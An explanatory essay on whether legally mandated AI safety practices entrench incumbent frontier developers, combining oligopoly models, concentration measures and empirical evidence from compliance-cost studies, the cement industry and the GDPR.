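# Do mandatory AI safety practices entrench incumbents, and would that make AI more or less safe?

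## The two claims in dispute

A safety mandate legally requires developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to follow some safety practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents, or waiting for approval before release. The European Union's AI Act has placed such duties on the makers of the most heavily trained models since August 2025, and several bills in the US Congress would go further. These rules are aimed mostly at frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

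Critics say that such laws will protect that handful. A company with tens of billions of dollars in sales can easily afford a compliance office and an auditor, but the same expenses may ruin a company with a few million. So incumbents, the companies already among the leaders when a rule takes effect, gain an advantage over entrants, the companies trying to join or catch up with them. Critics often also allege regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. They tend to conclude that a law meant to make AI safer will leave fewer companies in control of it and therefore make it more dangerous.

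That argument combines two claims. The first is that safety mandates favour incumbents, and the second is that a market with fewer developers is less safe. Either can be true while the other is false. Some people reject the second claim and think fewer developers would make AI safer.

If a costly audit rule drove half of the small developers out of business, the market claim would be true, but AI might still end up safer because the survivors, facing less competition, may take longer over testing. Vipra and Korinek (2023) raised this possibility in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They argued that competition might push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated market could lead producers to take more account of the risks they create. They also saw dangers in concentration. If the whole economy runs on one model or a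 few, a single fault can spread everywhere, and the companies behind those models have more scope for regulatory capture. They recommended keeping the market open to new firms while regulating the leading producers somewhat like public utilities, including through safety standards.

Now suppose that three developers are more dangerous than ten, but that the law exempts every company below a high coverage threshold (the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a law applies) and costs the rest almost nothing. The danger claim is then true, but it gives no reason to oppose the mandate, because the mandate doesn't change the number of developers. The claim might be a reason for antitrust action.

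### Putting the claims into one sum

Even someone who accepts both claims has a comparison left to make, between what the mandate does for safety directly and what it does by changing the market:

> total change in risk = the mandate's direct effect on safety practices + (change in concentration × effect of concentration on risk)

Concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market at a given time. The market claim is about the change in concentration, and the danger claim is about the effect of concentration on risk. Because the sum multiplies the two, the indirect effect is zero if either is zero. A duty can also raise risk directly, without changing the market, if it moves engineers from finding faults to filling in forms.

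The sum is a simplification. It treats the effect of concentration as constant, although going from two developers to one may matter far more than going from ten to nine. Its parts can also interact. For example, an understaffed regulator may be able to inspect five companies properly but not fifty.

### What a mandate can require

"Regulation" in this debate covers duties that differ enormously in how far they reach into a developer's business. Roughly from lightest to heaviest, a law can require a developer to:

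- publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them;
- issue transparency reports about its models and notify the authorities of serious incidents;
- test its models for dangerous capabilities, or let a government body test them;
- pay for an outside audit, perhaps by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses whether a developer's safety measures are adequate;
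- withhold or withdraw a model that a regulator has found dangerous;
- wait for a regulator's approval before releasing any covered model at all.

Publishing a framework has the widest support. The Washington think tank CSIS saw signs of consensus around it in *Toward a Federal Framework*, even while the federal government was opposing state regulation of frontier AI. Bills usually combine several duties. Saxena (2026) described one in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that covers transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. The FRONTIER Act began in the House as a bill for independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

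By December 2026 the proposals had become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills, none of which is law: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act adds full licensing, so a developer would need approval before each release of an advanced model.

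Who does the checking matters as well as what they check. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy organisation Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement on the FRONTIER Act on Capitol Releases. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), doubted the need to build a private industry from scratch. It argued that with roughly five frontier developers to assess, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warned that a duty to pass a test before release is only as effective as the testing agency's staff and tools allow. An agency that falls behind either approves models without adequate testing or delays their release, and those two failures would have very different consequences.

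### Fixed and variable costs

A fixed compliance cost does not grow with the size of the firm. Writing a safety framework, for example, takes about as many lawyers and engineers for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. A variable compliance cost grows with the business. For example, a developer that must review suspicious accounts needs more staff as the number of those accounts rises.

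Let *F* be the fixed cost, *S* a company's yearly sales, and *v* the variable cost per dollar of sales. Compliance then takes up a share of sales equal to *F*/*S* + *v*. Take an invented rule with a fixed cost of $10 million and a variable cost of a tenth of a cent on the dollar. A company with sales of $50 billion spends 0.12 percent of them on compliance. A company with sales of $100 million spends 10.1 percent. The whole gap comes from the fixed part, which is why the market claim depends so heavily on how much of a mandate's cost is fixed. (AI has the same lopsided costs even without regulation, since training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, and this favours large firms too.)

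Some duties are harder to classify. Testing is required for every new model, so it burdens a small developer that releases as often as its large rivals more than one that releases rarely. Waiting several months for approval could put an entrant that depends on investors' money out of business. But waiting also hurts the leaders, because the companies behind them can use the time to catch up. If the coverage threshold exempts those companies from the law, an approval rule might even weaken the incumbents' position.

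### Few firms, or the same firms

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, in percentage points, of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Imagine a market in which five developers hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent:

> 40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850

Squaring the market shares gives the big firms most of the weight. Dividing 10,000 by the result shows that this market is about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal-sized firms.

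Suppose a mandate's fixed cost forces the smallest developer to close and all its customers go to the largest. The shares become 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent, and the HHI rises by 400 points to 3,250. Whether the mandate reduces risk overall depends on how much it cuts risk directly and how concentration affects risk. Suppose the direct cut is 8 units, again an invented figure. If every 100 points of HHI add 1 unit of risk, the increase in concentration adds 4 units, and the mandate still reduces risk by 4. If every 100 points add 3 units, the increase adds 12, and the mandate raises risk by 4. If concentration reduces risk, losing the competitor adds to the mandate's benefit.

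The HHI does not measure entrenchment, which critics of mandates care about, perhaps more than they care about the number of firms. Entrenchment is a fall in the chance that other companies will overtake or join today's leaders. If the developer with 10 percent and the developer with 40 percent trade places, the index stays at 2,850. A mandate could also entrench the leaders without changing anyone's market share this year, by discouraging a company that would have entered next year.

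A few companies dominate frontier AI, but the leader has changed often of late. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026) traces the lead from OpenAI in the autumn of 2025 to Google and then, by spring, to Anthropic. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion.

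But all of that reshuffling took place among companies already at the frontier, so it is weak evidence about outsiders' prospects. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected more and more developers to train at the largest scales, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers that had already begun. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the five developers that the group believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. The list includes xAI, as part of SpaceX, but not Inflection or Mistral. Challengers fall behind for many reasons, so counting those that do so after a law takes effect will not by itself show that the law was the cause.

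Kumar and Manning also measure concentration without sales figures, using the share of a year's training computation that goes into the largest training run. If that run uses half of the total, at most two developers can have trained a model on that scale, and if it uses 5 percent, at most twenty can have. In most of the years they examined, the share was between 10 and 50 percent, so the maximum was between two and ten developers.

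### The frontier market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. The other large American developers are Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba trail them, and their best models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) estimate in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the best open models lag the frontier by about six months.

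How concentrated this market is depends on what one measures. The table shows first-quarter 2026 revenue and user figures from Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* alongside estimates of computing power from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It gives computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Share of global revenue | Monthly users | Computing power used, end of 2025 |
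|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31.4% | 65 million | 1.19 million chips |
| OpenAI | 29.0% | 900 million | 1.74 million chips |
| Google | 12.1% | 750 million | 1.58 million chips |
| Meta | 1.4% | 1,000 million | 1.00 million chips |
| xAI / SpaceX | 1.4% | 66 million | 0.62 million chips |

Anthropic ranks first by revenue and last by users, while Meta is close to the reverse. Across all the companies Counterpoint Research names, including Chinese ones, the HHI is roughly 2,100 by revenue and roughly 1,600 by users. These figures are estimates and need some care. For instance, Counterpoint's text gives Anthropic's monthly revenue per user as $16.2, but its table gives $33.3, and only the table's figure fits the totals.

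Revenue matters most in judging who can absorb a compliance cost, but how to count it is disputed. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion, or about $70 billion by Anthropic's method, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI often counts only its own share. Using Anthropic's method for both companies reduces Anthropic's lead from about $31 billion to about $11 billion.

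Usage figures help measure a different worry, how many people a faulty model would reach, and they vary even more. In late May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of AI assistant users, Google's Gemini 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 percent, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Those shares imply an HHI a little above 3,000. Another firm, Graphite, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That share alone would put the HHI above 6,500.

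Computing power is the better guide to who could train the next dangerous model. It is spread fairly evenly among the five American developers. Counting only those five, the HHI is about 2,200, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms. Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that either may have had more. Ownership of the chips is distributed differently, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, yet they supply most of the open-weight models that keep the frontier developers under pressure.

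## How a fixed cost of compliance reduces the number of firms

Whether a fixed compliance cost drives firms out of a market depends on how much profit the least profitable firms have to spare. A start-up with high margins can spend 20 percent of its sales on compliance and stay open, while a firm that barely breaks even may close over a cost of 1 percent. R Street's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* starts instead, as critics' arguments often do, from the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's sales.

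### How many firms a market can hold

Economists usually work this out with a model from the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published it in 1838. Several firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. The derivation here follows AUEB's *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of university lecture notes. Let *S* be the size of the market, *x* one firm's output and *X* the output of all firms together. The price is 1 − *X*/*S*, and producing a unit costs nothing, so a firm earns

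> x × (1 − X/S)

A firm expands until one more unit would lower the price on its other sales by as much as the unit brings in, which happens where 1 − *X*/*S* − *x*/*S* = 0. If *N* identical firms all do this, each produces *S*/(*N* + 1), the price is 1/(*N* + 1), and each firm earns

> S/(N + 1)²

The square is there because a new rival hurts the others twice. They sell less, and they sell it more cheaply.

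Now give every firm a fixed cost *F*, and let firms enter until the next one would lose money. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* expresses this as a condition on whole numbers, that *N* firms can cover the fixed cost and *N* + 1 could not:

> S/(N + 1)² ≥ F > S/(N + 2)²

Take a market with *S* = 100 and *F* = 3.5.

| Number of firms | Price | Each firm's profit before fixed costs | Largest added cost each firm could bear |
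|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.78 | none |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 11.11 | 7.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25.00 | 21.50 |

Suppose four firms each earn 4 before paying a fixed cost of 3.5, which leaves each a profit of 0.5. A fifth firm would reduce everyone's earnings to 2.78, too little to cover that cost, so it stays out. If a safety mandate adds a fixed cost of up to 0.5 per firm, profits fall but the number of firms and the price don't change. If it adds 0.6, four firms can no longer all cover their costs. One leaves, the other three earn 6.25 each, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration rises from 2,500 to 3,333. No other firm leaves until the added cost exceeds 2.75.

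### The marginal firm

The effect of a law is hard to forecast because outsiders cannot easily tell how much added cost firms can bear before one leaves. A market of this size holds four firms whenever the fixed cost *F* is between 2.78 and 4, so each firm may have anywhere from 0 to 1.22 to spare. If every value in that range is equally likely, an added cost of 0.1 has about an 8 percent chance of removing a firm, and an added cost of 0.6 has about a 49 percent chance. When ten firms share the same sales, each has at most 0.13 to spare, and an added cost of 0.1 removes one about three times in four. The same added cost is therefore less likely to remove a firm from a market that already has few, although each loss matters more there.

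With an added cost of 0.6, each of the three remaining firms makes a profit of 2.15, over four times its profit before the mandate. These firms gain at any added cost between 0.5 and 2.25. Below 0.5, no firm leaves, so every firm's profit falls. In this model, then, a fixed cost helps incumbents only if it removes a competitor or keeps one from entering.

Losing a firm doesn't necessarily make society worse off. AUEB also derives the number of firms that would give buyers and sellers together the greatest benefit, and free entry produces more firms than that, because a new firm takes much of its business from existing firms but adds another full fixed cost. In the example, the best number is two. Going from four firms to three raises the combined benefit slightly, from 34 to 34.6, even after subtracting the cost of the mandate and without counting any gain in safety. Buyers do worse, however,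 because the price rises. The result also depends on the firms selling identical products, and it leaves out any innovation that an extra competitor would bring.

The example also assumes that a firm can avoid the fixed cost by leaving. Suppose the four firms have already spent their 3.5 and can't recover it, as with a developer that has paid for a training run. Leaving would now save them only the compliance cost, so they stay for any added cost up to 4. If one of them fails for an unrelated reason, a replacement would have to pay both costs, 4.1 in total, to earn 4, so no firm would enter. A mandate could therefore entrench incumbents without causing any firm to close, and counting closures after the law took effect wouldn't reveal it.

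Even the figure of four firms is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Vickers (1989), in *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium*, showed that when fixed costs are not sunk, so firms can still avoid them, the number of firms can be stable at quite a wide range of values.

### What the model leaves out

So far *F* has been a given, but in some industries firms choose it. The economist John Sutton studied markets where firms compete by spending on research or advertising. Firms in these markets spend more as the market grows, because winning is worth more. If the market in the example quadrupled and *F* stayed at 3.5, there would be room for nine firms. If *F* also quadrupled, there would still be room for only four.

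Frontier AI looks more like the second case because its training runs keep getting larger. That makes it difficult to blame a law for the small number of developers. The developers can also absorb a higher compliance cost, because in the larger market each of the four has 2 to spare instead of 0.5.

A leader can also profit from a rule that drives nobody out of the market. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) modelled a dominant firm with small competitors. If a rule makes each additional unit more expensive for the small firms, they produce less, and the leader can charge more or sell more. The leader gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost, as when a rule costs it $1 per unit but raises the price by $2. Salop and Scheffman added that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Unlike a price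 war, raising rivals' costs doesn't require the leader to lose money first. A purely fixed cost doesn't change the cost of an extra unit, so it helps the leader only if it makes rivals exit or deters new firms from entering.

A fixed compliance cost can also burden start-ups more because they pay more to raise money, a disadvantage separate from the size of their sales. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, names financing constraints as one way that regulation could hold small firms back. An entrant typically pays for compliance before it has sold anything. Suppose compliance costs $1 million and sales begin two years later. A company that borrows at 8 percent needs $1.17 million of later profit to justify the expense, while a start-up whose investors want 40 percent a year needs $1.96 million.

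Incumbents have usually also learned how to comply. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, describe one-time costs of understanding the rules, building systems to follow them and getting to know the regulators. Newcomers must pay these costs when they can least afford to. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova found that agencies with overlapping responsibilities also disproportionately harm small firms.

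### Forces that keep firms in the market

A mandate may increase demand. Buyers who can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one may buy neither, and a credible certificate can change their minds. In the example, with an added cost of 0.6, the market has to grow by only 2.5 percent for all four firms to survive. If it grew by 48 percent, there would be room for a fifth. A certificate might also be worth more to an unknown entrant than to a leader whose name buyers already trust.

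It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or invent legal cases, but they have less reason to pay for protection against the hazard externality, the part of the risk created by one developer's choices that falls on others. For example, few customers would probably subscribe to a model because it won't help strangers build weapons.

Costs that vary with output reduce the number of firms less than fixed costs do. If a charge of 0.06 on every unit sold replaces the fixed compliance cost, the price rises from 0.20 to 0.248, so buyers bear four-fifths of the charge. Each firm pays 1.13 in total, and all four stay in business. A fixed cost half that large would have forced one of them out.

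Firms can buy compliance work from a specialist instead of each bearing the full fixed cost. If an auditing company spends 1.2 to learn the rules and serves all four firms, it can charge each of them 0.3 for work that would have cost each 0.6 to do alone. So far businesses seem to buy little of their compliance work from outside. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in American finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing.

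Legislators can also exempt small firms, as several AI laws do. An exemption spares new firms the cost of compliance until they grow past the threshold. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* warns that this gives small businesses a reason to stay small, and recommends withdrawing the relief more gradually as they grow. An exemption can therefore make entry easier and still protect incumbents, because the cost returns for the growing firms that might have caught up with them.

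### Which firms pay the most

Trebbi and colleagues estimated how much American firms spend on compliance. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with payroll data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance under their narrower definition and 3.33 percent under a broader one that includes taxes. If fixed costs dominated everywhere, this share would fall steadily as firms got larger, but the study did not find that pattern.

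The share spent on compliance rises with firm size up to around 500 employees and then falls. At the peak, it is about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small businesses and the fall to fixed costs. Large companies concentrate the work among specialists, whose share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. Differences in enforcement don't appear to explain the pattern.

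So the heaviest burden falls on companies that have outgrown their exemptions but can't yet spread the cost widely. This puts would-be challengers at a disadvantage, but the amounts are modest. On the narrower definition, the gap between mid-sized and very large firms is around 0.3 percent of payroll. The data also cover only existing firms, so they omit any company that never opened because of the cost of learning the rules.

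Singla instead used machine learning to collect the cost estimates that federal agencies must make for their major rules, covering 1970 to 2018. These estimates average $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones. They are official forecasts, with environmental rules the largest part, while Trebbi and colleagues count wages that firms actually paid. Small firms may end up spending less than the forecasts because they do less than the rules require. Still, the results differ enough that it isn't settled whether regulation costs small firms more across the whole economy.

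### Regulation and concentration across industries

Singla then compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment at small firms fell by 1.5 percent and employment at large firms rose by 1.4 percent. Rules that agencies had proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that some other change in those industries caused the result.

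These effects are small for a doubling. But regulatory costs grew by about $1 trillion over the period, so Singla estimates that regulation explains 31 to 37 percent of the rise in American firms' market power. Singla also studied the entry of new firms, which is closer to entrenchment. New firms normally enter an industry when its companies become more valuable relative to their assets, and higher regulatory costs weakened that response.

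Other estimates are consistent with this but use a less reliable measure of regulation. According to American Action Forum's *Excessively Burdensome Regulation Negatively Impacts Competition*, Gutiérrez and Philippon found that doubling an index of regulation lowers the yearly growth in the number of small firms, relative to large ones, by 2.5 percent. The index comes from RegData, a database that counts restrictive words in federal regulations. Trebbi and colleagues checked RegData against a 2005 law that exempted oil and gas facilities from some environmental rules. The word count rose after the exemption, even though the share of wages that the industry spent on compliance fell.

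Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, built a model in which firms differ in size, so a fixed cost drives out the least profitable firms and their customers move to the rest. As the model implies, they found that larger firms were more likely to lobby for strict rules. They also found more business closures in industries where regulation had increased, and small firms accounted for all of the difference. More heavily regulated industries tended to grow more concentrated, but Macedoni and Weinberger call this only a correlation. Industries may concentrate as they mature, a process that Beraja and Buera (2026), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, model and apply to American digital and AI companies. Since industries often accumulate rules as they age too, regulation and concentration could rise together without either causing the other.

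### Entry into the cement industry after 1990

The winners and losers from regulation are easier to identify in a study of one law in one industry. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) examines American cement makers before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Cement is expensive to transport, so it is sold in regional markets, which typically have four firms each. The amendments required every large polluter to obtain an operating permit. New plants also had to pass an extra round of environmental certification, which industry sources expected to add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building each plant.

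Ryan checked that estimate against firms' behavior. A firm builds a plant when it expects the profits to exceed the cost, so Ryan could infer roughly what firms think building costs from how often they build, given the profits available. He estimated that the average sunk cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million, which is at least four times the increase the industry sources had expected. The other costs he estimated hardly changed.

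Ryan simulated the effect on competition in a market with two established firms and two potential entrants over 200 periods. Four firms were active in about 132 periods under the old entry costs, but in only 78 under the new ones. The average price rose from $66.82 a ton to $68.36, and buyers lost about $63 million. The larger incumbent's profits rose by 6 percent, or $33 million, whereas an ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have shown it worse off. The margin of error is wide enough, though, that the true gain could be close to zero.

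The historical data are less clear than the simulation. Ryan counted 15 entries before 1990 and 4 afterwards, but exits also fell, from 51 to 6. The industry was shrinking much faster before the amendments than after them, and fewer exits left less room for new firms. Because the comparison is between two periods in one industry, anything else that discouraged building in the 1990s would look like an effect of the law. Ryan also left out the benefits of cleaner air, which were the purpose of the amendments.

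In another simulation, Ryan started with an empty market and four potential entrants. Higher entry costs again meant fewer firms and higher prices, but this time the producers' combined profits fell, from $43.9 million to $33.4 million. Every firm had to pay the higher entry cost, and firms were willing to pay more to enter because they expected fewer competitors later.

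## What happened to market concentration after the GDPR

Ryan's cement makers gained from a rule that made new plants more expensive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised concentration among the companies that supply technology to websites, at least for some months, although very few of those companies closed. The regulation took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based.

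The GDPR's main requirements are that firms protect personal data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches, and answer people who ask to see, correct or delete their information (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández et al., 2024, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*). Many firms must also appoint a data protection officer. The officer's salary is mostly a fixed cost, while the costs of answering requests and securing data rise with the amount of data a firm holds. Surveys cited in the paper put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Large firms therefore spend about forty times as much, though their sales may be thousands of times greater.

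The GDPR also raised the maximum fine. It had been between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country, according to Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. It is now €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is larger.

### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell their advertising, count their visitors or play their videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors as the page loads, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, started from the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. After accounting for overlaps and failed scans, they had 27,303 sites. They visited each one 14 times between late May and early December 2018, through a connection that made them look like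 a user in France.

The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15 percent. Three-quarters of that fall came within a couple of days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, so the HHI for all vendors rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171.

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Google's services went from 28.8 to 31.9 percent of all ties between sites and vendors, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Without those two companies, the HHI fell by 6 percent, from 46 to 43. This fits poorly with a simple explanation based on compliance costs, under which larger vendors should have gained on smaller ones throughout the market, not only at the top. Both companies also lost business in absolute terms. Facebook, for example, was on 49.8 percent of the sites before the deadline and 45.0 percent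 a week later.

An HHI of 146 is so low that it must count Google's services as separate vendors, since a single company with 28.8 percent of the ties would contribute 829 points on its own. If Google is counted as one company, its contribution rises from 829 points before the deadline to 1,018 after it, which raises the index by nearly 190 points. For comparison, American regulators start to look closely at mergers that add about 100 points.

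The table shows the four largest vendor categories. The last column gives the share of sites that kept the leading vendor, out of those that had used both it and a rival and then dropped one of them in the first week.

| Category | HHI before | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks | Kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% | 74.3% (Google) |
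| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% | 87.2% (Facebook) |

Concentration didn't rise everywhere. It fell in a few small categories, such as customer-service chat tools.

By December the overall effect had disappeared. The average site used slightly more vendors than before the law, and the HHI for all vendors was within 1 percent of its starting level. Advertising was the main exception. Sites still used 6 percent fewer advertising vendors than in May, and that market was still 6 percent more concentrated.

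Why the effect faded is less clear. Websites had already been adding vendors at about 6 percent a year, but Johnson and colleagues calculate that this growth would explain only about a fifth of the recovery. They suspect that weak enforcement also contributed. Regulators repeatedly criticised the industry but imposed no significant fines on it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey by the EU's central privacy regulator, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the resources to do their job.

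Two later episodes fit that suspicion. In autumn 2020 an advertising trade body introduced stricter consent rules, and in spring 2021 the French authority set its own enforcement deadline. Vendor use fell and concentration rose both times. If enforcement drives these changes, the December 2018 figures understate the effect of a firmly enforced law.

The study has no control group, because the law also covers foreign websites with European visitors, and the study includes only one scan from before the deadline. Still, a sudden drop within days of a legal deadline is hard to attribute to anything but the law. The December figures are much weaker evidence, because other things could have changed in 27 weeks.

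### Why websites kept the largest vendors

The smaller vendors mostly lost customers but stayed in business, whereas firms in the free-entry model leave the market. The largest vendor to disappear from mainly European sites had served only 101 of them, and over the whole period new vendors added about as many ties to sites as departing vendors removed.

Those customers had a legal reason to choose vendors carefully. As Peukert and colleagues explain, a website may share responsibility when a vendor breaks the GDPR, and users can sue the site for the damage. Site owners usually can't inspect how an advertising company handles data, so a well-known company with a large legal department looks safer. In *Data minimization & concentration*, Johnson and Shriver illustrate this with "Nobody gets fired for choosing IBM," an old saying from corporate purchasing.

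Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Concentration rose by 19 percent among vendors likely to handle personal data, but by only 6 percent among the rest. Before the GDPR, economists had proposed another mechanism, that users would more readily consent to sharing data with companies they recognised. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this, since the HHI rose by 25 points both on sites that had installed a consent tool and on sites that hadn't.

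They could not rule out the possibility that Google and Facebook simply had better products. A site that has to cut its list of vendors will keep the ones that earn it the most money. In 2018 neither company had joined the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent choices, so using them lawfully took extra work, but sites kept them anyway.

Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European ones. Johnson and colleagues think this may be because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with little European business risked just as large a fine for far fewer European visitors.

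### A larger sample and a smaller effect

Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after it. They too found that Google gained, but by much less. Its market share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent, and the HHI rose by 16 points, or 1.7 percent, from 951. Their index counts Google as one company, so the comparable figure from Johnson and colleagues is the rise of nearly 190 points. When Peukert and colleagues excluded Google, they found no significant change in concentration. Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising but fell by 1.1 in video, where it had started at 76 percent.

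The two studies measured different things. Peukert and colleagues relied mainly on visits from computers in California, which would miss any change a site made only for Europeans. They also adjusted for existing trends and estimated the shift over six months, whereas the 17 percent figure compares two dates about a week apart, the second when vendor use was at its lowest. Their estimate for the HHI rests on only 37 observations.

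Their data do allow a comparison between sites with more and less exposure to the law. Outside the world's thousand most visited sites, European sites with European audiences cut their requests to third-party vendors by about 8 percent. Sites with neither a European owner nor a European audience cut theirs by about 2 percent, although the GDPR doesn't apply to them. Peukert and colleagues read this as a sign that the law had influence beyond its legal scope. If so, those sites are not a clean comparison group either.

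Together, the studies are good evidence that the GDPR shifted market share towards Google, but they don't establish whether the shift was large or lasting.

### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

The most dramatic figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

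This comparison, too, is mostly between before and after the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues used developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, as a control group. But 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared in the following year, compared with 38 to 50 percent in the six countries. Either the GDPR affected developers worldwide, which is possible because most apps sell across borders, or something else was removing apps everywhere.

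A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues for the second explanation. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to work with recent versions of Android, and then carried out the first large clean-up in its app store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR took effect, much as it had before.

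Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that requested none. But Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules, so either the GDPR or Google's enforcement could explain the pattern.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because entry had also halved in Apple's store by late 2018. The fall began before the GDPR took effect, which could have been because developers anticipated the law or because the market was filling up.

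The apps that never launched mattered more for competition than the apps that closed. The closed apps accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so their exit hardly changed market shares. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages unpromising projects also prevents some future successes, which entrenches incumbents.

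### Money for new companies

If investors backed fewer European start-ups, incumbents would have fewer challengers later. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States. The number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones and the money per deal by 39.6 percent, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. For companies up to three years old, the number of deals fell by 19 percent.

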